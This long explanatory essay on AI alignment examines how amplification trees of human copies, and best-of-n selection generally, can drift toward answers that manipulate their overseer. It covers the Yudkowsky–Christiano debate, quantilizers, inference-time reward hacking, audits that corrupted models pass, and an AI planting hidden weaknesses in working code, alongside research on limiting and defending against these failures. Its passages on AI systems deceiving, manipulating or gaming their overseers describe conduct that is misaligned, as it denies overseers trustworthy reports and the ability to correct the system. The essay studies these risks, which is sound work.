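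Training a model to behave more safely may often make it somewhat worse at following instructions, so selection may not have caused the losses. But a search for the highest safety score doesn't penalize a loss that the check permits. Using four times as many questions would roughly halve the permitted loss. The researchers could also require evidence that the loss is small before accepting a method.

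### What a program offers that a judge does not

A proof checker is close to an ideal evaluator. It accepts a proof only if every step follows, so searching through more attempts doesn't produce false proofs. Someone still has to check that the formal statement means what it should. Georgiev and his co-authors used a proof checker to confirm a construction from AlphaEvolve in three dimensions. In four dimensions, the proof was too difficult for the automatic tools, so they had to check it by hand. For the ministry's choice between two dams, no program can score the whole recommendation, although one could check the arithmetic in the flood estimate.

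Ordinary scoring programs are less reliable, and fixing one fault doesn't rule out others. But once someone finds a fault, they can often say exactly which answers the program misjudges. In the polygon problem, it misjudges polygons whose distances are unequal but differ by less than the tolerance. A verifier that uses exact arithmetic rejects all of them, however many candidates the next search compares. The researchers can also run their earlier winners through the corrected program to find out which results were real.

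Nobody can fix Hugh's weakness for tidy explanations in this way. Warning him about it may make him distrust sound explanations because they are tidy, and nobody can list the drafts that would still fool him.

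## Whether honest copies make an honest tree

The tree in the dam example gave the ministry bad advice although all 911 copies meant well. People who have studied amplification disagree about whether such a tree still counts as aligned. Their most detailed exchange was in 2018. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and an early AI alignment researcher, wrote a long critique of amplification, and Christiano added replies throughout it.

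### The man in the Chinese Room

Yudkowsky starts by arguing that a system can be misaligned even if all its parts are aligned, a point he expected Christiano to accept. He compares the tree to the Chinese Room, a thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle. A man who speaks only English sits in a room and follows written instructions for answering Chinese messages in Chinese. Searle concluded that following a program isn't enough to understand a language. Yudkowsky thinks the room as a whole can understand Chinese even though the man doesn't, but then the man can't control what the room writes. If it orders a meal, he can't make it order his favourite dish, because he doesn't know which characters are about food.

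Christiano had once described to Yudkowsky a tree of people who each live for a single day and pass questions around, with nobody understanding the whole process. Yudkowsky called this a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy". He argues that a person's good intentions guide only the things that person understands. His example is Hessian-free optimisation, a calculus-based method for training neural networks. Suppose the copies know only arithmetic and are bright enough to learn algebra by the end of their day. Yudkowsky couldn't see how any number of them would invent the method, unless they were following a program that none of them understood. They also couldn't tell whether the program was using the method for good or ill. Letting them depart from the rules when they saw fit wouldn't help, because they wouldn't know when to do so.

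This argument is most convincing for subjects that nobody can explain to a copy in a day, but floods can be explained in that time. Every copy in the dam example knew what a flood estimate was, and the top copy could have found the fault by looking at the old river records. But no copy understood the pattern in their choices, because each saw only that he had picked the clearest of a few explanations. A tree can therefore have Yudkowsky's problem even when every message in it is easy to understand.

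His other example is closer to the dam. With enough copies, he writes, the tree might end up running a genetic algorithm that is smarter than the copies and maximises their approval. He imagines copies with an IQ of 90 who express approval by writing down large numbers. People "are not secure systems", he says, so he would expect a much smarter system trained on those numbers to hack the copies by finding whatever makes them write large numbers.

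Yudkowsky doesn't explain how well-meaning copies would come to run such an algorithm. One way is by repeatedly choosing among drafts, which provides the variation, shared ranking and inheritance that a genetic algorithm needs. But his algorithm can generate new ways to win approval, while a tree that only picks among honest drafts can select a misleading one only if an honest drafter writes it by accident. "Hacks them by default" is therefore too strong for a tree with two or three levels of choosing. It is more plausible for a tree with eight levels, or one in which drafters keep revising to satisfy a reviewer.

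### Christiano's answer

Christiano replied that he had never argued that a system of aligned parts is aligned. He thought misalignment comes from specific optimisation pressures, which a designer can try to keep out. He wanted to start with weak agents that do no problematic optimisation internally, combine them in a way that makes them more capable without introducing such optimisation, and then repeat the process.

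Christiano accepted the point about the genetic algorithm. He wrote that aligned agents can implement unaligned optimisation, "and then we're back to square one". He thought the real disagreement was about how far people can break up intellectual work. If Hessian-free optimisation splits into steps that a copy can understand and judge, the tree can find it without a blind search. Christiano hoped to settle this by finding simple tasks on which he and Yudkowsky expected different results, and running the experiment.

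Yudkowsky also doubted that anything kept the tree on course. He imagined a neural network that plays Go slightly better when it runs longer. Developers might train a second network to jump straight to the state the first one reaches after 100 steps, and then continue from there. Unlike AlphaGo Zero, which learns from who won, this system has no outside information about whether its moves are getting better. It ends up with whatever answer the original network would have settled on. Christiano agreed that amplification can't do better than letting a human think for as long as he likes, but he believed that people, even with little time each, would eventually converge on good enough answers.

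He was more guarded in a separate discussion. He wrote that, if all goes well, one can think of HCH as a human thinking for a long time, but that this human would not automatically be aligned, and neither would a man who somehow lived for 10,000 years. The dam example shows how the comparison can fail. One Hugh with 911 days would probably have read the old records himself and worried about them, while the tree used the same 911 days and kept the work of only eight copies.

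### The missing premise

Christiano's position requires that each copy is trying to help whoever asked him, and also that the tree becomes more capable without any optimisation towards things the operator doesn't want. Cotra listed the second premise among the conditions for the scheme to work. The position depends mostly on this premise, because a tree that meets it is almost by definition safe from this kind of failure.

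Sensible copies don't guarantee an honest tree. Copies of the same Hugh could make up both the tree that checks a long proof line by line and a tree with eight levels of choosing. He would be equally sensible in both, but only the second would select among rival answers, so his good sense can't explain why the first is free of selection.

To see the danger and refuse to hold so many contests, even a sensible copy would have to know how many levels of choosing there are above and below him, and which weaknesses he shares with the other copies. The developers could tell him the number of levels. The shared weaknesses are harder to know, and he can't recognise the drafts that exploit them, because a draft he saw through wouldn't win.

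Hugh has one advantage over an official in an ordinary ministry, who can decide only for himself. The copies all think alike, so if one Hugh adopts a rule, the others probably will too. If he reads three drafts instead of ten, he can expect the copies at the other levels to do the same, and eight levels would then compare 6,561 candidates instead of 100 million. Hugh could supply some of the missing premise this way, but he would need to understand selection as well as have good intentions, and the tree would lose some of the benefit of searching.

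Christiano doesn't claim that good intentions are enough. He described two ways for a group to become incorrigible, and both start with members who are trying to cooperate. But he is also optimistic for a reason that the philosopher David Udell reports in *HCH and Adversarial Questions* (2022). Harmful ideas turn up in the tree by accident, while its designers can add safeguards on purpose. Deliberate effort should make better use of extra computing power, so the safeguards should pull ahead of the harmful ideas as the tree grows.

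That is a good argument about hazards that copies come across by accident, but it is weaker for selection, because the comparisons that make the tree useful also increase selection. To keep the risk constant, the safeguards would have to let through about a tenth as many exploits with each added level of best-of-ten. Safeguards run by more copies of Hugh may not manage this, because they would share the weaknesses that the exploits use.

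### A mistake or a change of aim

When a misleading report wins, one can say that the tree was trying to help and made a mistake. Christiano's definition of alignment seems to support this reading, because it depends on what a system is trying to do, not on whether it succeeds. The dam report would then be like the ticket the well-meaning assistant buys for the wrong day.

The ministry's answer also depended more on Hugh's taste than on the facts, which is a reason to think that the tree has in effect been aiming at approval. Suppose the river can produce floods twice as large as everyone thinks, and only the old records show it. The winning report doesn't use those records, so it would be word for word the same. But if Hugh distrusted neat explanations, a different report would win, although nothing about the river had changed.

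The definition doesn't settle which of these readings is correct. In a 2018 essay about it, Christiano calls it extremely imprecise, partly because it is unclear how to apply words like "intention" and "motive" to an AI system. He does reject the simple assumption that a system wants whatever its training rewarded. Evolution selected humans for reproductive fitness, but it would be wrong to say that people are trying to have as many descendants as possible. By the same reasoning, choosing answers by approval doesn't prove that the tree is trying to win approval.

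But Christiano's essay doesn't imply that the tree shares the copies' motives either. He says an aligned assistant can make errors, including building an unaligned AI while trying to build an aligned one. A copy who sets up a contest between drafts may be making this error. An aligned copy would then have set up an unaligned system, so two people could agree about every copy's motives and still disagree about the tree's.

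In an exchange with Christiano, Yudkowsky described a program that solves Rubik's Cubes and also uses the computer's memory to send secret phone signals. It is easy to test that the program solves the puzzle but hard to test that it does nothing else. Christiano replied that training rewards only the ability to solve the puzzle but can produce an agent with a further goal of its own. His reply helps separate two claims about changed aims in the tree. The weak claim is that approval decided which document won, and this is true of the dam report, even though a document has no goals. The strong claim is that something in the tree now pursues approval, and a single misleading report is little evidence for that.

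Distillation could make the strong claim true. Stuart Armstrong, another alignment researcher, imagined an overseer who asks several models for a plan and stops when one offers a plan he likes. If developers train the next model on the results, it learns to quickly produce plans he likes. Armstrong expected that after a few more rounds the models would be extremely good at manipulating the overseer, who would have only those same models to help him detect it. He gave no evidence that this would happen so quickly. Wei Dai objected that the account Armstrong was criticising had left out corrigibility, which is meant to stop this kind of drift, but added that corrigibility might be as hard to learn as human values.

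People care about the label partly because mistakes sound less dangerous. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher who commented on Christiano's definition, liked separating motivation from competence because an AI that is trying to help is much less likely to cause something like human extinction. Wei Dai disagreed about where the urgent problems lie. He wrote that an AI that sincerely wants to improve the world for people might in effect search for cases in which their values give the wrong answer, or come up with moral arguments that are wrong and extremely persuasive. A tree that selects for convincing answers is a clear example. Selection pushes its mistakes in the same direction, while ordinary mistakes are tolerable partly because their directions vary.

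A copy could also manipulate the operator deliberately and with good motives. A reader of Udell's paper argued that an aligned HCH would lie in exactly the cases where its human would, given the same enormous resources. He pointed out that a person might do something with a trillion dollars that they wouldn't do today. In his extreme example, the copies learn that the world will end unless they output "42", and somebody then asks them for the capital of France, so a well-meaning tree answers "42". For the tree to stay honest, then, Hugh must be kind and also unwilling to mislead the operator, even for the operator's own good.

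### What happens when the operator asks

Whether the tree would notice the error and correct it if asked matters more to the ministry than what the failure is called. Asking the copies whether they misled anyone wouldn't help, because all 911 would truthfully say no. The ministry would learn much more by asking to see the four flood estimates that the section writer dropped. Honest copies would hand them over, whereas a system that was deliberately hiding something could falsify or withhold them. A fresh copy who had to explain why the chosen estimate was the lowest would then soon find the missing records. The copies' honesty would therefore help the ministry find the error, even though it didn't prevent the misleading answer.

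The answer also depends on how the operator asks. Suppose the ministry tells the tree about the old records. Nearly every copy would give the right reply, which is to admit the fault and raise the estimate. But one reply in 10,000 contains a sincere, wrong argument that the old records don't matter, and this argument convinces any copy that reads it. If a single copy answers, the chance of getting this argument is 0.01%. With four levels of best-of-ten it is 63%, and with eight it is practically 100%.

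With one copy answering, the tree behaves like the assistant who bought the wrong ticket and exchanges it once he is told. With eight levels of choosing, it behaves like a system trying to keep the operator's approval, because it responds to an objection with whatever will get the operator to drop it. The copies have the same motives in both cases, so which description fits the tree better depends on how strongly it selects. An operator who uses the full tree to check its own answer may also get a worse check than one who gives a single copy a day to do it.

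Repeated audits create a similar problem. Armstrong warned that any imperfect test for corrupted models puts pressure on the models, and that a corrupted one might look "more saintly than the saints". Suppose an audit passes 95% of sound reports and 10% of misleading ones, and the operator reruns the tree until a report passes. If half of the tree's reports are sound, about 90% of those that pass will be sound, but if only one in a hundred is sound, that falls to about 9%. An operator who doesn't know how often the tree produces misleading reports therefore can't tell how much to trust one that passes.

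Correction is also easier when an answer can be checked against a fact, as the ministry can check the flood estimate against the river. Armstrong pointed out that truthfulness isn't enough to prevent manipulation, because a summary of true statements can still push a reader towards almost any decision. When the ministry asks whether cheap electricity is worth moving three villages, the top copy's choice of which true facts to include may determine what the ministry thinks, and it isn't clear what an unmanipulated answer would be.

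After distillation there may be no rejected drafts to ask for, so the operator has to rely on how closely the model imitates the people it learned from. Yudkowsky found this the most interesting part of the scheme, because an exact imitation of a trustworthy person would be as trustworthy as that person. But he thought the guarantee weakens quickly as the imitation becomes less exact. A model that behaves like Christiano with five fewer IQ points would probably still be safe, but one that only passes for human could have any flaw that people fail to detect. Christiano agreed that he couldn't rely on perfect imitation. He was counting on smarter overseers with some insight into how the model works, and said he would be largely convinced that his approach was doomed if either such oversight or reliable training proved impossible.

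Cohen and Hutter are more optimistic about imitation. They argue that advanced imitation learners would probably not cause human extinction, and they find flaws in several stories about how a subroutine inside such a learner could take over its behaviour. If they are right, copies are less likely to become dishonest in this way. But their argument is about a single imitator, and the dam tree went wrong even though every copy still behaved like Hugh.

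The two sides still disagree. In a comment under *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, Yudkowsky guessed that he and Christiano had two critical disagreements. One was whether corrigibility has a simple core that scales and that developers can find by searching for ways of thinking that seem corrigible over a short range. If there is such a core, a model that learned it would keep inviting correction as it grew more capable. If there isn't, the developers' search has the same weakness as the tree's, because it selects what seems corrigible to them.

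### Human habits as the likelier failure

Udell's paper is about a more dramatic danger than a flood estimate. He worries that a copy might read something that changes his goals, and then start deceiving the copies above him. The text could be a powerful ideological argument, or a sound proof that someone will torture him unless he obeys. Udell thinks such texts plausibly exist, since nobody designed the human brain to be secure and people have explored only a tiny fraction of possible texts.

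Charlie Steiner, who had written about HCH the year before, thought this was the wrong thing to worry about. He argued that rare texts that break a reader are almost impossible to eliminate but don't matter much, because they probably won't turn up unless a powerful adversary searches for them. He was more concerned about *attractors*, which can arise without an adversary. An attractor is a small set of messages such that a copy who receives one tends to write another from the set.

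Steiner introduced the idea with a scene from Yudkowsky's Harry Potter fan fiction. Harry sets up a time loop that should be stable only if a note from his future self contains the prime factors of 181,429. The note he finds warns him not to mess with time, and it frightens him so much that he copies it out and sends it back. A tree of fixed depth has no such loop, but its messages can still be passed on because of how they affect the reader.

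Steiner expected more ordinary attractors in HCH. One copy frames a problem in a certain way and the others adopt the framing, or a sad message makes the next writer sad. These patterns persist because when one message departs from them a little, normal human reactions bring the next one back. A precise sequence of flashing lights that brainwashes people into passing it on would be a poorer attractor, since a small copying error could ruin it.

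A habit can build up even when nobody attacks the tree or chooses between drafts. As a made-up example, suppose copies that receive a calm message write an alarming one 2% of the time, and copies that receive an alarming message write a calm one 5% of the time. A message that starts out calm then has a 13% chance of being alarming after eight copies have passed it on, and a 29% chance in the long run.

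Udell replied that Steiner was right, and that attacks would be less of an issue as long as nobody creates an adversary inside the tree. The objection is weakest at that condition. In another discussion of AI alignment, someone asked where the adversarial selection is supposed to come from, and Topper gave the general answer that it comes from "the system itself", or from the search that produced it. He adds a point he credits to the computer scientist Stuart Russell, that when people forget to specify something, optimisation tends to push it to an extreme. In the dam example, the copies never specified that a report should keep its doubts, and the winning report had none.

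A tree that compares 100 million drafts can therefore produce the manipulative answer an adversary would, even if none of its copies is an adversary. Udell notes that human thinkers have produced few texts that overturn a reader's goals, and infers that human thought is inefficient at finding them. This is more reassuring about what a single copy will write than about what eight levels of selection will choose, although the tree still can't select a text that honest people never write.

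Steiner's objection holds up better as a claim about which failure comes first. Common human weaknesses take much less searching to find than rare attacks, and choosing among drafts makes them spread faster. Suppose 2% of drafts are alarming and copies always prefer an alarming draft to a calm one. Choosing the best of ten drafts raises the share of alarming ones to 18% after one level and 87% after two, while simple repetition in the earlier example reached only 13% after eight. Steiner himself saw that searching makes attractors worse. He expected that if the copy at the top searched widely for arguments that might change his mind about a philosophical question, the search would return attractors instead of the truth.

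A commenter on Steiner's post objected that this argument proves too much. If a good imitation of human researchers is bound to end up in a strange attractor, then the researchers themselves will probably end up there too. Steiner mostly agreed, but he thought a tree would be worse off than ordinary researchers. Its members are all the same person, they communicate through narrow channels, and each has to produce an answer, whereas a person can carry an unfinished thought to the next day.

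## Limiting how hard the tree searches

If developers can't correct Hugh's weakness for tidy explanations, they can still reduce its influence on the answer. The copies could compare fewer drafts, or not always pick the one they like best. Both changes also lose some of the benefit of searching.

### Drawing lots among the best drafts

In 2015, Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a compromise called the *quantilizer*. It starts from a distribution of answers that people trust, such as the drafts an ordinary copy would write, and picks at random from the top fraction q, ranked by score. With q = 0.01, a copy might ask for 10,000 drafts, keep the 100 he likes best and pick one of those at random. If q is 1, he picks at random from all the drafts, and as q approaches 0, he comes closer to always choosing his favorite.

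Let γ(x) be the probability that an unselected copy gives answer x, P(x) the probability that the quantilizer does, and c(x) the harm that x would cause, which is never negative. The quantilizer never makes an answer more than 1/q times as likely as it was, so

P(x) ≤ γ(x)/q, and therefore Σ P(x)c(x) ≤ (1/q) · Σ γ(x)c(x).

Expected harm is at most 1/q times its unselected level. This bound holds for any c, so nobody has to know what the harm is. If a method made some answer more than 1/q times as likely, the guarantee would fail, because all the harm might lie in that answer. A quantilizer does as well as possible within this limit by giving the top answers as much probability as it allows. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), the announcement of Taylor's work, calls quantilization optimal among methods with this guarantee.

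Suppose again that one draft in a million contains an exploit that fools every copy. With q = 0.01, a single choice returns an exploit at most once in 10,000 times. If acting on an exploit would cost the ministry 10 billion euros, the expected harm rises from 10,000 euros for a draft picked at random to at most 1 million euros.

Best-of-100 does about as well, since it also raises the chance of an exploit at most a hundredfold. The quantilizer's advantage appears when a copy can easily produce many more drafts. A copy who takes the best of a million drafts returns an exploit 63% of the time. If he picks at random from the best 10,000 of them, the chance is still at most one in 10,000. The extra drafts show him more precisely where the top 1% begins, but he still picks at random from within it.

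The bound doesn't protect against common weaknesses. If 2% of drafts are alarming and the copies always prefer alarming drafts, every draft in the top 1% is alarming. MIRI also warns that the method depends strongly on the distribution it starts from.

### Eight cautious choices in a row

Suppose every copy in an eight-level tree uses a quantilizer with q = 0.1. Each choice looks cautious, because it makes an exploit at most ten times as likely. But the copies at the second level choose among answers that the first level has already selected. If all copies rank answers the same way, the first level leaves the top 10%, the second leaves the top 1%, and the eighth leaves the top hundred-millionth. The bound for the whole tree is

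P(x) ≤ γ(x)/0.1⁸ = 10⁸ · γ(x).

For exploits that occur once in a million drafts, this bound on their probability is 100, which guarantees nothing because no probability exceeds 1. The tree would in fact fail, because the exploits make up the top millionth of the drafts, and after six levels an ideal quantilizer can choose only exploits. Six levels of ordinary best-of-ten would return an exploit only 63% of the time.

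The limit therefore has to apply to the whole tree. If the developers allow a total factor of 100, each of the eight levels can use a q of about 0.56, so each copy discards only the worst 44% of the drafts. Alternatively, two levels could use q = 0.1 while the copies at the other six pass on a draft at random. The developers would have to tell each copy how much selection he may add, because he sees only his own choice and can't work this out alone.

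Distillation also uses up the allowance. If the next model learns from selected answers, its first drafts no longer come from the distribution that people trusted. Ten rounds of training on the better half of the answers can make an answer up to 1,024 times as likely as it was originally, before the new tree makes any choices.

Choosing the parts of an answer separately creates a similar problem. Suppose the flood, cost and village sections of a report each have a one in a hundred chance of omitting a certain warning. A single omission does little harm, but all three together would be disastrous. Without selection, this happens once in a million reports. If the drafter uses q = 0.1 for each section, it can happen once in a thousand. If he uses q = 0.1 for complete reports instead, it can happen at most once in 100,000.

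MIRI acknowledges that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games, where an agent makes many decisions. Taylor's example is a program that buys or sells one share every minute. Another computer happens to record the trades as ones and zeros, and after a million minutes it runs the record as software. The trusted distribution buys and sells with equal probability. A rule that only limited each trade to twice its usual probability would let the program choose every trade, and so write the code for a dangerous AI.

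### What a limit gives up

The limit P(x) ≤ γ(x)/q applies to good answers too. If one draft in ten million contains a crucial insight, a tree with a total factor of 100 has at most a 1 in 100,000 chance of selecting it. This doesn't matter much for routine work, but finding a cure for cancer or helping people supervise an AI smarter than they are requires answers that ordinary copies would hardly ever give.

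A tree can still reach an answer that no single copy could reach by dividing the work. For example, 10,000 copies can check a proof by taking one line each. No single copy could check the whole proof in a day, and the tree doesn't have to choose among competing answers. Limiting selection therefore hinders this kind of tree very little, but it seriously hinders one that depends on a copy writing a brilliant draft.

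Ryan Carey (2019), in *When to use quantilization*, works out which assumptions make the guarantee worthwhile. He divides the value of an action into a part the developers score and a hidden part they forgot to specify. He assumes that people don't often make the mistakes they forget to mention, so the hidden losses under the trusted distribution are at most C on average. If the hidden part can greatly lower an action's value but never greatly raise it, quantilizing gives the best guarantee. The value is then at least the average score of the top fraction q, minus C/q.

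Suppose scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and C is 0.01. The guaranteed value is 1.65 for q = 0.1, 1.93 for q = 0.03 and 1.67 for q = 0.01. For q = 0.001 it is −6.6, far worse than passing along a random draft. A moderate search is best, but developers who underestimate C will search too hard.

The guarantee fails if the hidden part can also be extremely good. Ordinary actions may have enormous side effects that are good about as often as they are bad, so they cancel out on average. Choosing by the visible score could then keep the bad side effects and lose the good ones. Carey concludes that the only safe option in that case is to imitate the trusted distribution without any selection. He thinks this situation arises in fully general, autonomous tasks, whose consequences may reach far into the future.

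Carey was somewhat reassured by projects that imitate human reasoning by splitting it among many people. A tree of copies is such a project, but by his argument it is safe only as long as it imitates, and a tree that picks the best of ten drafts at every level no longer does. Carey thought experiments were needed to find out how useful quantilizers are for narrower tasks. LessWrong's *Quantilization*, last edited in late 2024, still describes them as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design.

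### Stopping best-of-n in time

Researchers have tested more practical limits on language models. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* introduces HedgeTune, a method for finding the point at which further selection stops helping. The developers collect a sample of answers and give each one two scores, one from the ordinary judge and one from a better source, such as a reward model that is too expensive for everyday use. Let Q(u) be the average true quality of answers at the judge's rank u. HedgeTune looks for the n at which the winner's average quality stops changing:

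∫ Q(u) · (1 + n ln u) · uⁿ⁻¹ du = 0,

with the integral running from 0 to 1. The paper proves that, under its assumptions, quality has at most one turning point as n grows, so a standard numerical method can find it.

Suppose a draft's quality equals its rank, on a scale from 0 to 1, except that the top millionth of drafts are exploits with quality 0. The winner's average quality is highest at about n = 1,000 drafts, where an exploit wins one time in a thousand. If an exploit's quality is −1,000 instead, the best n falls to about 32. The right amount of searching therefore depends on both how rare exploits are and how much damage they do.

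In a tree, n has to be the total number of candidates that compete for the final answer. With a limit of 1,000, each copy in a three-level tree can choose among ten drafts, and each copy in an eight-level tree can choose among only two or three. If the developers tuned n for one copy's choice and then used 1,000 at all eight levels, the tree would compare 10²⁴ candidates. They should therefore tune n on the answers that the whole tree produces.

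A copy can also compare the same number of drafts but not always take the one with the highest score. In *soft best-of-n*, he picks draft i with a probability proportional to e^(λrᵢ), where rᵢ is its score. With λ = 0 he chooses at random, and with a very large λ he nearly always takes the highest-scoring draft. If two drafts score 0.9 and 0.8 and λ is 10, he picks the higher-scoring one 73% of the time. HedgeTune raises λ until a higher score no longer goes with higher true quality among the answers soft best-of-n selects.

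The paper also proposes *best-of-Poisson*, which picks the highest-scoring draft from a random number of drafts, equal to one plus a draw from a Poisson distribution. Its divergence is within 0.007 nats of the minimum needed to achieve the same average score from the judge. Because it raises the judge's score efficiently, it needs tuning just as much as ordinary best-of-n.

To test the methods, the researchers first built a deliberately faulty judge. It scored most of a small language model's 60,000 answers to one prompt correctly, but among the answers it scored highest, a higher score meant lower quality. When this fault affected the top 5% of answers, well-tuned soft best-of-n achieved about 10% higher true quality than ordinary best-of-n, starting at about n = 50. The researchers then trained small reward models on comparisons from a larger "gold" model, in some runs with a quarter of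 the labels wrong. Where quality rose and then fell as selection got stronger, tuning found the peak. Some reward models disagreed with the gold model throughout, and for these the best setting was no selection.

This was possible because the gold model had scored 12,600 answers to each prompt. Human graders would score far fewer. A sample of 10,000 answers would almost certainly miss a one-in-a-million exploit, and if one did appear, graders with Hugh's weaknesses would give it a high mark. Quality would then still appear to be rising, so HedgeTune would recommend more searching. Tuning can deal with a flaw that shows up regularly and that someone else can see, such as a reward model's preference for long answers, but it offers little protection against the rare arguments that make very deep trees dangerous.

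### Making extra drafts harmless

In ordinary best-of-N, the number N decides both how likely the copy is to find a good draft and how much the judge's errors matter. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, showed how these effects pull against each other. Leaving out constants and logarithms, and with quality on a scale from 0 to 1, the result falls short of a good answer by at most

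C/N + √N · ε.

Here ε is the judge's typical error on unselected answers (the square root of its mean squared error), and C now measures how rare good answers are, not Carey's average loss. If a good answer means a random one from the truly best tenth, C is 10. With ε = 0.01, both terms are 0.1 at N = 100. At N = 10,000 the second term reaches 1, and the guarantee is worthless. This isn't just a weakness of the proof, because Huang and colleagues also construct cases in which the shortfall grows with √N.

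Their alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, gives each answer the probability

P(x) = γ(x) · max(0, (r(x) − λ)/β),

where r(x) is the judge's score and β sets the degree of caution. The threshold λ (a different quantity from the λ in soft best-of-n) makes the probabilities add up to 1. The method draws N answers to estimate this threshold. It then goes through answers one at a time, accepting each with a probability proportional to how far its score exceeds the threshold, and returns the first one it accepts.

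Suppose scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and β is 0.005. The threshold is then 0.9, and an answer with a perfect score becomes only 20 times as likely as before. An exploit that occurs once in a million drafts has at most a one-in-50,000 chance of being chosen, whether the copy draws a thousand drafts or a billion. As with the quantilizer, extra drafts make the method more accurate but don't make it favor high scores more strongly.

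With the best β, the shortfall is roughly √C · ε, or 0.03 in the example above, compared with about 0.2 for best-of-N at its best N. Huang and colleagues prove that no method using the same information can guarantee a shortfall smaller by more than a constant factor. But the best β depends on C and ε, and developers may not know either one. The cap of 20 also applies to only one choice, so if every copy in an eight-level tree used it, the tree's combined cap would be 20⁸, or about 26 billion.

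Huang and colleagues tested the method on mathematics and science questions with four reward models. The clearest difference came with the weakest reward model on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems. When Phi-3-Mini, a small Microsoft model, wrote the answers, picking the highest-scoring of 8,192 lowered accuracy by 5.6% compared with taking a single answer. InferenceTimePessimism raised it by 0.9%, which is within the margin of error. With the strongest reward model, best-of-N raised accuracy by 13.1% and InferenceTimePessimism raised it by 12.4%.

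Many of the other differences were also too small to be reliable. The comparison somewhat favours the new method, because the researchers used the best β they found but left N at 8,192. Still, the results suggest that the method prevents a substantial loss when the judge is bad and does little harm when the judge is good. Huang and colleagues expect larger benefits where quality is more than a matter of right or wrong, for example when someone also grades the reasoning in a proof. Most documents in the dam example are of that kind.

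### Chance among acceptable answers

Randomness can also remove an AI's unintended freedom to choose among acceptable answers. Many tasks have a large number of these, so a misaligned AI could write working code every time and still plant weaknesses that help it later. *Unexploitable search*, a proposal from researchers working with the UK AI Security Institute, would train the AI in a game to prevent this. Bob secretly chooses a rule that labels some answers evil, and Alice, who doesn't know the rule, gives an answer. Bob wins if the rule labels her answer evil and he can produce a similarly good one that it doesn't. With unlimited computing power, and answers that simply pass or fail, Alice's best strategy is to choose at random, with equal probability, among all the answers that pass. If every bad answer has a good neighbour with a similar score, at least half of her answers will then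 be good. That is a weak guarantee, and a critic in the comments thought the game might push an honest Alice into giving bad answers half the time. The researchers replied that being nice would remain close to her best strategy, but they had no experiments yet. The method addresses a hidden aim that an AI pursues across many acceptable answers, which honest copies don't have. It could stop Hugh's taste from deciding between two equally sound reports, but if he wrongly accepts a misleading report, the random choice may still pick it.

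### Who should run the search

Developers might not accept even a perfect limit on search. In an online discussion of iterated amplification, a supporter of the scheme considered ways to stop training from finding and exploiting a flaw in the overseer. One was something like quantilizing, with a penalty that keeps the model close to an imitation of the overseer. These ideas seemed "tricky but maybe helpful" to the supporter, who thought the flaws needed fixing anyway because trying many actions and taking the highest-scoring one is too good a method to give up. An AI that couldn't do it would struggle to compete with one that could. Amplification would also run into the problem of exploited flaws without any such penalty or search in training, since it magnifies whatever optimising the people in the tree already do.

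Another participant answered that it matters who runs the search. An overseer who runs it himself knows the question, so he can decide how many candidates to test and avoid generating the kind that might trigger a flaw in his own judgement. A training process searches much more crudely, because its designer has to choose the safeguards in advance and apply them to every question.

This is an advantage for the tree. Hugh could have a program test thousands of shapes for the dam's spillway in a reliable simulation, but ask for only two drafts of the section on whether to move the villages. However, he knows less about the tree than about the question. Even if the copies above and below him choose just as sensibly, their selection still multiplies, so he would need the developers' limit as well as his own judgement.

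The argument about competition is also hard to dismiss. If a judge's only fault is normally distributed noise, a developer who stops at 100 drafts instead of 100 million gives up more than half of the improvement and has to trust competitors to do the same. The supporter of amplification mostly hoped to avoid this loss through security amplification, which tries to make the overseer harder to fool.

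## Making the judging copies harder to fool

If developers won't limit the search, they need judges who can withstand it. Christiano hoped that a group of copies could be much harder to fool than any of its members, so that developers could safely run a very wide search for whatever the group rates highest. Whether this can work depends on why copies go wrong, because adding copies corrects only some kinds of failure.

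### Lapses and attacks

Christiano imagines that on one day in a million he might feel an irresistible urge to watch the world burn. *Reliability amplification* means combining agents who occasionally lapse like this into a group that lapses much less often, say on one day in a billion. Suppose three copies vote on whether a dam design meets a safety standard. If each has an independent one-in-a-million chance of lapsing, at least two will lapse in only about three of every trillion votes. Voting works less well on open questions, because three honest copies will write three different reports and none will have a majority.

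Showing the same input to more copies doesn't protect against an attack, because a clever argument that would persuade one copy to sabotage the project would persuade all of them. *Security amplification* means combining copies into a group that is harder to attack than any single copy. Christiano measures security by how hard it is to find an input that makes the system behave badly. He wants each round to multiply that difficulty, for example by doubling the work an attacker needs, so that attacks become infeasible after a realistic number of rounds. The first copy must already be fairly secure, as Christiano thinks a careful person is. The method removes only the weaknesses that a model inherits from Hugh, so flaws introduced by training need a separate remedy.

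A search can make even independent errors dangerous. Suppose a reviewer wrongly approves a certain flawed draft 10% of the time. A panel of three independent reviewers, deciding by majority vote, approves it only 2.8% of the time. But if the drafter can resubmit it to up to 100 fresh panels, there is a 94% chance that at least one will approve it.

### Questions too simple to be dangerous

Christiano's argument for security amplification assumes that attacks are complex, meaning that finding one takes many bits of selection. Let k_A be the complexity of the simplest attack on a single copy, and k_0 the complexity of the hardest questions that the copies can't break down any further. The argument works if k_0 is smaller than k_A.

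Suppose k_A is 40 bits and k_0 is 25. The ministry sends a 60-bit question that would corrupt anyone who read all of it. The copies break it into pieces of less than 40 bits, which are too simple to contain an attack, and answer those. An attack on the group therefore has to be more complex than an attack on one copy. If developers build a larger group out of such groups, the threshold rises again. Christiano hopes it will eventually exceed the complexity of any attack an attacker could find.

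For this to work, he needs five things:

1. a procedure for breaking questions down;
2. a suitable measure of complexity;
3. a reason to think that every question above k_0 breaks into strictly simpler ones;
4. a reason to think that every question below k_0 is safe;
5. a reason to think that a group behaves corrigibly if all its members do.

Breaking up a question doesn't always make it simpler in Christiano's sense, which depends on the probability μ(Q) that his random process produces it. Suppose that half of the time, the process picks one of the N subquestions that come up in answering another random question. Then for a subquestion Q′

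μ(Q′) ≥ Σ μ(Qᵢ) / 2N,

where the sum runs over all the questions Qᵢ that lead to Q′. This guarantees that Q′ is simpler than the question it came from if that question accounts for less than 1/(2N) of the sum. With N = 16 the limit is 1/32, so a subquestion has to leave out about five bits of information about the original.

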